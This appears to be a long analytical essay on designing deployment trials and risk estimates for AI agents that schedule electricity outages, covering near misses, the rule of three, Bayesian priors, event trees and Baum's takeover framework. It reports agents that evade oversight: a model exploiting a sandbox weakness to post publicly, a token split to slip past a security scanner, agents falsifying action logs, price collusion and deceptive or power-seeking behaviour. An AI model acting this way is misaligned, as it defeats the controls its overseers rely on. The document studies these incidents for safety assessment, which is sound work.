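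A prolonged deployment study needs to fix its measures and end date in advance, or each reader can choose the figures that suit them. Two reports published three days apart disagreed about Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened on April 18. On May 12, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported $5,700 in sales against more than $16,000 spent from a budget of $21,000. Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained the loss. On May 15, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) gave a favorable verdict based on the first two weeks.

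The café's agent may also have had a memory failure during ordinary work. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon employee suspects that it forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context. A maintenance agent with the same weakness might approve a second outage because it had forgotten the first.

Simulation can compress a year of business into a much shorter test. In *Vending-Bench 2*, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for one simulated year, and each model's score is its average over five runs. TechFeed reports that each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in July 2026, turning $500 into an average of $11,182. In a competitive version, three models ran rival machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals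 in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Relations between agents can thus form and break down within one run, but a simulated year doesn't show how real staff behave after a year of working with an agent.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is far larger than any of these, with 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks according to Shapira and colleagues. It makes a poor experiment because a reader of the posts can't see what prompted them. Ash wrote about the secret there after its owner asked it to post a summary of the previous day, and another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. Someone who saw only the posts might conclude that agents had begun to police one another unprompted. The AI Village is much smaller but easier to interpret,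 since investigators could trace four days of pointless searching to one agent's invented contact list.

### A deployment that OpenAI paused

More serious failures appeared when OpenAI's staff began using a model built to work unattended for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) explains that the company had limited and monitored this use. OpenAI paused access after incidents that its earlier tests had not revealed.

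In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

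In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. The model said in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

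In response, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately, and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them behaving as intended for longer. This is direct evidence of one cause of goal drift and suggests that developers can reduce the drift.

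OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low-severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

The pause is a good example of what a prolonged study is for, but the evidence that the repair worked is weak. OpenAI gives no rates, designed both the safeguards and the test, and replayed only kinds of failure it already knew about. The account appeared a week after Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's attacking agents, and it doesn't mention that attack. Having few or no recorded incidents in one deployment doesn't show what a company's agents are doing elsewhere.

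### Gaps in the existing studies

None of these studies tested a system as large or as dangerous as the contractor's. *Agents of Chaos* had six agents, and each shop or café had one lead agent with a few helpers. None of the agents controlled machinery that could kill dozens of people. Each real deployment also ran only once, so an unusual result may be due to luck, the location or one persistent customer.

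Models are also replaced so quickly that a contractor that spends 90 days studying one may have to deploy its successor. Two of the agents in February used Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 by late July. Newer models don't always behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, better behaviour in Opus 4.8, and worse behaviour again in Claude Fable 5.

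One remedy is to save the situations a model faced as well as its results. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) describes turning the operating histories of the company's shops, cafés and radio stations into repeatable tests. The contractor could give a new model the records and memories that the old one had on day 60 and compare their next decisions. This would take days instead of months, but it wouldn't show what the new model would have written in its own memory over those 60 days.

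### Choices in the design

With a fixed budget, running more agents means running fewer repetitions. At the earlier illustrative price of $5 per simulated agent per day, 10,000 agents would cost $4.5 million for 90 days. That money could fund one population of 10,000, which would show behaviour that only appears in large groups, or twelve populations of about 800, which would show whether a problem develops every time or only by chance. Since the isolated trial has already run the full population for two weeks, the longer study should favour repetition.

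A study should run long enough to cover several cycles of the slowest regular process. If the contractor plans outages monthly, 90 days cover three cycles. The study should count decisions as well as days, because an agent may be idle much of the time. The café's agent, for example, is active only in short sessions about 30 minutes apart.

When agents' decisions have real consequences, the agents must deal with tired dispatchers, late suppliers and awkward equipment, but their mistakes can also do harm. The study can let them make real decisions where an error would be harmless and use a copy of the network for everything else. Adversaries should work in the copy, free to try again after a failure and to approach the agents through different channels, because Ash's impostor succeeded only by changing channels.

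A comparison group must differ from the main group in only one respect. To find out whether accumulated memory causes errors, for example, the contractor can erase the memories of half the populations every week and leave everything else the same. It should also keep the model, tools and permissions fixed throughout the study. If it gave the agents more authority on day 45 and errors then rose, it couldn't tell whether the added authority or the passage of time was the cause.

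Outsiders need protection from agents they never agreed to deal with. *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026) reports that Ash published the names of six researchers without their consent and that an agent in San Francisco dismissed a human worker. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has built in protections for the people its agents employ. The contractor should ask crews and dispatchers for consent, let them withdraw without a penalty, and bar agents from hiring, dismissing or disciplining anyone. Suppliers should know when an agent is writing to them. The contractor can't ask everyone in a city for consent, so the regulator should approve the study, and no real decision in it should be able to cut off a customer.

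The log should include every message, action and result, each change to an agent's memory, and the version of every model and instruction. It should also record what people do. In *Agents of Chaos*, an owner shut an agent down because it seemed to be caught in an endless exchange with another, but it later emerged that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going. The agents must not be able to edit the log, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their action records. Sensors and crews should supply separate evidence of what happened on the network.

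### Near misses and leading indicators

A study can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether the barriers work. It can look for near misses, events in which much of a pathway to harm occurred before something stopped it. Suppose three barriers stand between a dangerous request and a blackout, and each fails independently 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, the contractor could expect these numbers:

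| Barriers that fail | Requests |
|---|---|
| exactly one | 294 |
| exactly two | 3 |
| all three | 0.01 |

The three near misses in the middle row would show which barriers fail together, long before a blackout is likely. But if all three barriers depend on the equipment register, one false entry could defeat them at once without any near miss beforehand, so a low count of near misses is reassuring only if the barriers don't share a weakness.

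Staff should rate a near miss by what would have happened if the last barrier had failed. In one case that OpenAI rated as low in severity, many of the model's processes were stuck, so it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command timed out and did nothing. The low rating may be right for that machine, but if a model on the electricity network tried to open every breaker in a substation and failed only because of a slow connection, staff should count that as a serious event.

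A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before harm occurs. *Agents of Chaos* suggests several, including false reports of completed work, background programs with no end condition, and memory files that never stop growing. Repeated attempts after a refusal are another, given how OpenAI's model treated the scanner. The contractor can also track how long the dispatchers spend on each request. If the average falls from 60 seconds to 15 while requests stay equally difficult, the dispatchers have probably stopped checking.

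None of these studies measured how well such signs predict serious harm. The contractor should therefore choose signs that correspond to a step in a known pathway to such harm, and treat a change in one as a reason to investigate. The contractor also shouldn't score the agents on these signs, because an agent that loses points for false completion reports may learn to write reports that are harder to check.

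### A 90-day trial for the electricity network

The following design and its figures are invented. The trial runs from December 1 to February 28, so that it includes the coldest weeks.

A live group of 400 agents proposes outages in four districts, and a dispatcher approves or refuses each one. Separate software restricts the outages to lines that can be shut off without cutting off any customer. Four similar districts, chosen at random, keep their existing human schedulers for comparison. With only four districts in each group, a single storm could distort the result, so the contractor should compare individual decisions as well as totals.

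The other 9,600 agents work in 12 isolated copies of the network, with 800 agents in each. Agents in six copies keep their memories for the whole trial, and agents in the other six lose theirs every Sunday. If keeping memories makes no difference, the chance that all six copies with lasting memory will have higher error rates than the other six is 1 in 924. Outside testers attack every copy in the same way during the last 30 days, so the first 60 show how agents behave without attackers. On day 75, engineers give all the copies a wrong demand forecast, a cold spell and a tripped line at the same time.

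Ten of the 200 robots take part, working on switchgear that engineers have disconnected from the supply. The trial therefore can't measure how well the robots perform live switching, where a single error could kill someone.

To measure the dispatchers' attention, the contractor adds five dangerous requests a day to their queues, or 150 every 30 days. The dispatchers have agreed to this but don't know which requests are planted, and separate software stops those requests from reaching the switching schedule. If the dispatchers approve three of these requests in the first 30 days and 12 in the last 30, their attention has probably declined.

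| Measure | How to obtain it | Investigate if | Stop the live group if |
|---|---|---|---|
| False completion | compare 200 reports a week with sensors and crews | more than two are wrong | one wrongly describes a line as safe to work on |
| Dispatchers' attention | planted requests | dispatchers approve more than 5% in 30 days | they approve more than 10% |
| Goal drift | give copies of the same 50 agents the same requests on days 1, 30, 60 and 90 | five more agents fail than on day 1 | any agent tries to exceed the outage limit |
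| Memory errors | check 500 stored statements a week | the share of errors doubles | a false entry leads to an approved outage |
| Workarounds | look for refused requests that return in another form | the number rises two weeks running | one defeats a barrier |
| Hidden contact | search for messages outside the planned channels | there are any | agents discuss how to avoid a limit |
| Near misses | count dangerous requests that only the last barrier stopped | there is one | two have the same cause |

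Any contact with an unauthorised outside system, change to the log, or injury should stop all the agents at once, including those in the copies. The person with the power to stop the trial shouldn't be responsible for its schedule or budget. Staff should practise using the stop command every week.

Weekly checks produce false alarms. If a measure has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck in any week, it has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in 12 weeks. A stricter threshold, with a 0.4% chance of a false alarm each week, would lower the 12-week chance to about 5%, but real problems would take longer to notice. The table therefore has two levels. The threshold for an investigation can be low because investigating takes little effort, while most of the stopping rules depend on events that should never happen by chance.

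After a stop, the live group stays off until staff have found the cause and tested the repair by replaying the event and variations of it. A timer should never restart the agents. The trial should run its full length even if early results are good, since the café looked like a success to some observers after two weeks. If the developer withdraws the model on day 70, the contractor can replay the saved situations with the replacement, but the count of days under realistic conditions restarts from zero.

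## What a record without a catastrophe proves

If the contractor's 90-day trial ends without a blackout, an injury or a breach of the outage limit, an assessor can calculate how strongly that record supports a claim of safety. The evidence is usually weaker than people expect, unless they already had good reasons to trust the system.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in one trial, where a trial may be a day, a mile or a decision. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance that n trials all pass quietly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the record leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

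(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n trials without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate p is about 3/n. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above this bound, a record with no catastrophes would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

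Thirty days without a catastrophe with all 10,000 agents therefore bound the rate at about 0.1 a day, or 36 a year. Nobody thought the rate was that high. Ninety such days lower the bound to 12 a year. To show that the system causes less than one catastrophe per 1,000 years, the contractor would need about 3,000 years without one.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing roughly 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. If the cars were safer, the estimate would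 take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

In 1993, the software engineers Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait about 1.14 million years for one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program that failed less often after each repair and extended the trend to 23 repairs, where the program would reach the target. Because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

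Records prove much more about common harms than rare ones. Kalra and Paddock expected a few million miles to be enough evidence about injuries and crashes if the cars performed perfectly. Waymo (2026) reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver, with 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same conditions. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate deaths from serious injuries. EVwire (2026) gives a later total of more than 220 million miles, which is still below the 275 million needed to support a claim about deaths, even with a perfect record. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, so it could cover 275 million in about 16 months, but the public is exposed to the risk while it collects this evidence.

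Waymo's results in Atlanta show that a record without serious crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries there, while a typical driver covering the same miles would have had about 1.2 on average. But a typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time.

### What counts as one observation

Over 30 days, 10,000 agents accumulate 300,000 agent-days. If the agents fail independently, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the chance that a particular agent causes a catastrophe on a particular day. The contractor might announce this figure as the risk, but 10,000 agents run every day, so the bound for the population is still 0.1 a day.

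When agents interact, the bound for a single agent fails too, because a false record or a bad convention can affect all of them together. For such dangers, 10,000 agents over one month count as one observed population. The approximation 3/n is inaccurate when n is this small, so the assessor needs the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95% after one observation without a catastrophe.

The right unit therefore depends on the danger. The invented figures below illustrate this for the 90-day trial, supposing none of these events occurred.

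| Danger | Unit | Quiet units in the trial | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes an isolated, dangerous mistake | one decision | 1.8 million | 1 in 600,000 per decision |
| 800 agents with lasting memory develop a dangerous habit over a winter | one population | 6 | 39% per population |
| Agents and dispatchers mishandle a cold spell | one cold spell | 3 | 63% per cold spell |
| 10,000 agents develop a dangerous habit over a winter | one full population | 0 | none |

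The second row counts six populations because the other six lost their memories every Sunday. Even the first row may be too favourable. If the 1.8 million decisions were repetitions of 5,000 kinds of situation, and every copy of the model responded to each kind in the same way, the trial would contain only about 5,000 independent observations, and the bound would be about 1 in 1,700. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address the related problem of failures that come in clusters. The two unknowns in their model are the chance that a run of the software fails and the chance that a run fails when the previous one did.

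Adding up small trials doesn't help assess dangers that appear only in large groups. A hundred separate trials with 100 agents each involve 10,000 agents, but they contain only about 1% as many pairs of agents as a single population of 10,000.

### How prior belief changes the answer

The rule of three does not use anything the assessor knew before the record began. Bayesian statistics expresses that knowledge as a prior, the probability assigned to each possibility, and updates it with the record.

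Suppose the assessor gives a 5% probability to the possibility that the system is dangerous, with a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, and otherwise takes the chance to be zero. A dangerous system has a 90% chance of a quiet year, and a safe one has a 100% chance. After one quiet year, the probability that the system is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.045

So the year has lowered it from 5% to only about 4.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other priors and longer records.

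| Prior probability that the system is dangerous | After 1 quiet year | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.35% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 47% | 26% | 4% |

Someone who starts at 50% needs about 28 years without a catastrophe to reach the 5% at which the first assessor started. Two people can therefore calculate correctly from the same record and still disagree for decades. Neither should start at exactly 0% or 100%, because no record can change those values.

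The strength of this evidence also depends on how likely a dangerous system is to cause a catastrophe each year. If that chance were 50%, one year without a catastrophe would lower the 5% probability to 2.6%. If it were 1%, the probability would fall only to 4.95%. A short record is therefore good evidence against dangers that would have appeared quickly, but it does little to rule out slow or rare ones.

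It is tempting to avoid the choice of a prior by claiming to know nothing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what follows if an observer treats every failure rate as equally likely in advance. After a quiet period t₀, the chance of a further quiet period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that the system will run quietly for as long again as it already has is therefore always 50%. After 90 quiet days, the contractor would have only a 20% chance of a further quiet year. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since it gives absurdly high failure rates the same weight as low ones. Although the prior is meant to express ignorance, it is a strong assumption and, in this case, a very pessimistic one.

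They then asked what a more confident observer would need to believe. Suppose a system passes a 1,000-hour test, and the observer concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by about four percentage points.

### Conservative priors

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that we met our design goal". Many engineers could defend a statement like this, but few could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with the statement gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

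Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Let ε be the failure rate the engineers aimed for and L the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. When the record contains no failures, the worst prior puts all the doubt at a rate just above L, because such a car is the hardest unsafe car to distinguish from a safe one. After n quiet miles, the result is approximately

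odds that the claim is true = prior odds × e^((L − ε) × n)

Zhao and colleagues set L at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The requirement rises to 476 million miles if the prior confidence is only 10%. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

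By the same formula, the electricity network would need about 750 years without a catastrophe to support a claim of less than one catastrophe per 1,000 years, if the contractor starts with 90% confidence that the network meets a much stricter design goal. With 10% confidence, it would need about 5,100 years. Even the shorter period, which is more than two thousand years less than the rule of three requires, is far too long to be practical. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the design goal, however long the record, because the engineers gave no reason to believe the network is safer than that.

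Zhao and colleagues show that the most conservative prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, may be too optimistic for another, such as what the expected failure rate is. An assessor who wants to answer both has to find the most conservative prior for each.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test without failures still provides information about how likely failures are. A model may refuse a harmful request every time a tester tries it and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such probabilities to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

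Jones and colleagues first estimated, for each request in a test set, the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour, either by sending the request many times or, for a specific answer, by reading the probability the model assigns to it. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability rises as the set grows. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability often follows a power law in the number of requests. They fitted this trend to the ten riskiest requests and extended it to larger sets.

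Suppose the riskiest of 100 outage requests has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁴) chance of getting a dangerous approval, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100 (10²) chance. The exponent has halved, from 4 to 2, while the number of requests has grown a hundredfold. If this trend continues, the exponent will halve again at a million requests, and the riskiest one will have a 1 in 10 chance.

Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used only 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also forecast how often models with different standing instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions,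 but the models only answered multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what an agent does.

The method suits the contractor's replays of old outage requests, since it can reveal a weakness before any dangerous approval occurs. But Jones and colleagues forecast only up to about a thousand times as many requests as they tested. At 50 consequential actions per agent per day, the full population would take about 180 million such actions a year, or 180,000 times as many as a test set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would resemble the test set and that attackers would not adjust to the model. The forecasts cover single responses, so they can't show what a group of agents will do over several months.

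### What breaks the inference

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same after producing the record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can add a new fault, and that only another long quiet period afterward would be evidence that it hadn't. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million quiet miles and then receives new software. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from the start. The figure is higher because engineers had 90% confidence that the old version met its design goal, whereas for the new one they have only a comparison with its predecessor. A contractor that installs a new model every few months may never build up a useful record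 for any of them.

A change in use has the same effect. The live agents in the trial could only shut down lines that customers didn't depend on. Ninety days without an incident on those lines are weak evidence that the agents would be safe with the lines into a city.

Adaptive attackers also invalidate the inference from a clean record to low risk, because they choose when and where to attack. There may have been no catastrophe only because nobody has found the agents worth attacking yet. Once the agents control important lines, a thief with a stolen login has more to gain and can keep changing methods until one works. An assessor can't treat such attacks as random events with a fixed daily rate.

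Some events also go unnoticed. The January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was missing from Anthropic's record until August. If staff would recognise only a fraction d of events, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). With d at one half, 30 days without a recorded event give the same bound as 15 days with perfect detection. If agents caused a blackout that killed sixty people, the deaths would be noticed, but investigators might blame the weather and leave the event out of the agents' record.

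Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either lets a driverless car proceed or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. They found that such data "may yield dangerously optimistic conclusions" even when assessors try to use it conservatively. They also point out that when a car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that it needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and a better log can't fully remove that difficulty. The contractor has the same difficulty each time a dispatcher refuses an outage. Its log should at least distinguish approving a dangerous outage from refusing a harmless one.

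The most extreme problem concerns catastrophes on the scale of Baum's takeover scenarios. If such an event would kill everyone, anyone reading the record must live in a world where it hasn't happened. They would find a quiet record whether the yearly chance was zero or 10%, so the record isn't evidence for either, and a 5% prior on the 10% chance stays at 5%. Philosophers dispute this reasoning. Others hold that the reader's survival is evidence, because it was more likely in the safe world, and that the ordinary update to 4.5% is correct. The dispute doesn't affect the electricity network, since a blackout that killed 60 people would leave plenty of people to record it. But a milder version of the problem applies if the contractor surveys other companies that use similar agents, because companies that had a disaster may have closed or stopped using them, and so be missing from the survey.

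### Two opposite errors

A dangerous system can easily produce a record without a catastrophe. A system with a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the year, would get through 90 days without one 97% of the time. The assessor should ask how many events the record would have contained if the system were dangerous. A low count is strong evidence of safety if the answer is dozens, as with serious crashes over Waymo's 170 million miles. But a dangerous system would be expected to cause only 0.03 catastrophes in the trial, so seeing none is almost no evidence of safety. Near misses are so useful because a dangerous system should produce many more of them than catastrophes.

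Without a record, the 5% prior stays at 5%, because a lack of testing is not evidence of danger. The pessimistic prior that Littlewood and Strigini examined would also imply that a new thermostat will probably cause a disaster within a year of a 90-day test. A new scheduling agent that can only write suggestions in a notebook is untested too, but it cannot operate a circuit breaker. It is reasonable to demand evidence before giving agents control of a city's power supply because the possible harm is so large, but the lack of evidence doesn't make a catastrophe more probable.

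### Judging a system without a long record

Since the record will be short, most of the assessor's confidence has to come from elsewhere. One source is experience with similar systems. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses, and the assessor starts with no view about its success rate, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that it will succeed again as

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

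If eight out of eight earlier systems ran without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 90% chance that the next one will too. This estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and no one has a good measure of similarity for software. Experience with 20 scheduling agents would be weak evidence of how 10,000 agents that can also operate switchgear would behave.

Design is often a better guide than the record. Littlewood and Strigini have more confidence in simple designs, small changes to systems that already work, and safety functions kept separate from the rest of the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. For the electricity network, a hard limit on parallel outages would lower the prior probability of a catastrophe, as would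 removing the agents' shell access or preventing them from editing the records that dispatchers rely on.

The prior probability of a catastrophe should be higher if a red team has completed most of a pathway to one, if similar agents have caused serious harm elsewhere, or if the agents can change a barrier. It should also rise after an upgrade to a more capable model, even if the agents' permissions stay the same.

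Some common reasons for confidence are weaker than they look. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system, which may leave out something important. Programs written by separate teams may share faults, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that they fail independently at the reliability levels that life-critical systems require. Enthusiasm for a development method isn't evidence unless someone has counted how often the method failed.

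The most practical approach is to make safety depend on a part that engineers can test thousands of times. In guidelines for British nuclear power stations cited by Littlewood and Strigini, the lowest failure rate assumed for safety-critical software was one in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, showing that rate takes 30,000 tests without a failure. If the contractor put the outage limit in a small separate program, testing it on 30,000 forbidden combinations of outages at ten seconds each would take three and a half days. If the program blocked them all and the agents then requested a forbidden combination ten times a year, it would let one through at most about once in 1,000 years.

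Butler and Finelli note that this kind of accelerated testing can work for systems that receive inputs slowly, if testers can quickly tell whether each answer is right. It wouldn't work for the agents themselves, whose behaviour depends on months of memory and on one another. The result also holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones and nobody can alter the program. It covers only the pathways that the outage limit blocks, not those that go around it, such as a robot opening a breaker without an approved outage.

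## Combining the evidence into a risk estimate

The contractor's evidence so far consists of test results, near misses and a short operating record. It includes no catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so the assessor has to build the estimate from how often each pathway starts and how often each barrier fails to stop it.

### An event tree for the winter blackout

An event tree begins with one event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether it holds. Multiplying the first event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

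In this invented tree, agents working from a wrong demand forecast request a dangerous set of parallel outages five times a year. Each request falls in a week cold enough for those outages to black out a city. Each of three barriers misses one dangerous request in 100. For simplicity, every such blackout counts as a catastrophe.

| Stage | How often the pathway gets this far |
|---|---|
| Agents request the outages | 5 times a year |
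| A checking agent passes the request | once in 20 years |
| The outage limit lets it through | once in 2,000 years |
| A control-room engineer approves it | once in 200,000 years |

If the three barriers fail independently, the final rate is 5 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 5 in a million per year. But all three rely on the equipment register. The checking agent reads the condition of each line there, the limit uses it to identify parallel lines, and the engineer consults it before approving. One wrong entry could get a request past all three.

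Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to include it is to estimate β, the share of each barrier's failures that have a cause which defeats all the barriers at once. If s is the number of starting events a year and q is the chance that a barrier fails, then

frequency = s × [βq + ((1 − β)q)³]

With β at 10%, the shared term is 0.001 and the independent term is less than one in a million. The city can expect about 5 blackouts in 1,000 years, a thousand times the earlier figure, even though each barrier is as reliable as before.

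| Share of failures with a common cause | Rate of catastrophe | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 in a million a year | 200,000 years |
| 0.1% | 55 in a million a year | 18,000 years |
| 1% | 5 in 10,000 a year | 2,000 years |
| 10% | 5 in 1,000 a year | 200 years |
| 50% | 25 in 1,000 a year | 40 years |

A fourth barrier that also relied on the register would barely change the 10% row. But suppose the contractor added a device that measures the actual load on the remaining lines and can block the opening of another. If it also failed one time in 100, but for unrelated reasons, the rate would fall to 5 in 100,000 a year.

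To estimate β, the contractor has to test one barrier on cases that another has missed, because testing each barrier separately doesn't show how often they fail together. Suppose a simulation produces 100 dangerous requests that the checking agent wrongly passed, and engineers review them mixed in with ordinary requests. The engineers should approve about one if the two barriers are independent, and about 11 if 10% of failures are shared. If they approve four, the best estimate of β is 3%, but anything from about 0.1% to 9% is plausible. The rate of catastrophe would then be between roughly 5 in 100,000 and 5 in 1,000 a year. This range assumes that whatever misleads both the agent and the engineers also defeats the outage limit, an assumption the contractor can check with the same 100 requests.

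### Why agents and their monitors fail together

The contractor can correct the register, but a weakness in a shared model is harder to find and remove. When a requesting agent and a checking agent run the same model, they miss the same problems, and an update can introduce the same fault into both on the same day.

A monitor can also adopt an error from the agent it watches, as Anthropic's monitor did when it read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning. β could therefore be well above 10% for a requesting agent and a checker built on the same model. The engineer isn't fully independent of them either, because a note that a second agent found no problem may encourage a quicker review.

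The tree works better for errors than for sabotage, because an attacker will search for the rare request that passes every barrier.

### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

A small calculated risk may be smaller than the chance of a mistake in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) set out this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, with the safety case for a particle collider as their main example. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, then

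P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the assessor calculates a risk of 5 in a million a year, thinks there is a 1% chance that the tree is badly wrong, and guesses that the risk would then be 1 in 100 a year. The total is about 105 in a million a year, or 21 times the calculated figure. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the tree is wrong, so making its barriers more reliable would hardly change the total. The assessor would gain more from asking a second team to build its own tree without seeing the first, since that might reveal a missing pathway.

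The argument can also exaggerate a risk, because nobody has measured the rate that applies when an analysis is wrong. An assessor who guesses 1 in 100 for every system will find every system dangerous. The guess should depend on what the agents can do, and be far lower for agents that can only make suggestions than for agents that can approve outages.

### Baum's method for takeover

An event tree needs a known sequence of steps, which no one has for an AI takeover. Baum instead listed seven characteristics that AI systems may need, taking the first six from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

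1. intelligence amplification, or increasing their own abilities;
2. strategizing, or planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition;
3. social manipulation, or getting people and institutions to help them;
4. hacking;
5. technology research, or inventing tools that give them power over people;
6. economic productivity, which could pay for resources or make human workers unnecessary;
7. dangerous goals, whose pursuit would lead to a catastrophic takeover.

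He then defined the risk R as

R = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophe, given that ability)

The first six characteristics determine the probability that a system is able to take over, and the seventh determines the probability of catastrophe given that ability. For illustration, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the ability and a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe given the ability multiply to a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Baum gave no numbers of his own because the characteristics affect one another in ways nobody can yet calculate. For example, skill at manipulation makes hacking easier, and income can pay for research. He also warned that the listed characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover.

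The second probability is easy to misjudge because it concerns systems that are already able to take over, and good behaviour by weaker systems is limited evidence of how those would behave. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the basic DeepSeek-V3.2. An assessor who combined the stronger version's capabilities with the weaker version's safety results would underestimate the risk.

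In July 2024, Baum judged that the models of the time had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. Planning was their clearest weakness. For example, when asked for a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed, GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which doesn't. Baum didn't put the probability at zero, because models might have undiscovered abilities or be hiding them, and nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires. His estimate is now out of date, but his list is still useful for checking what has changed.

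| Characteristic | Baum's view in 2024 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | What the evidence doesn't show |
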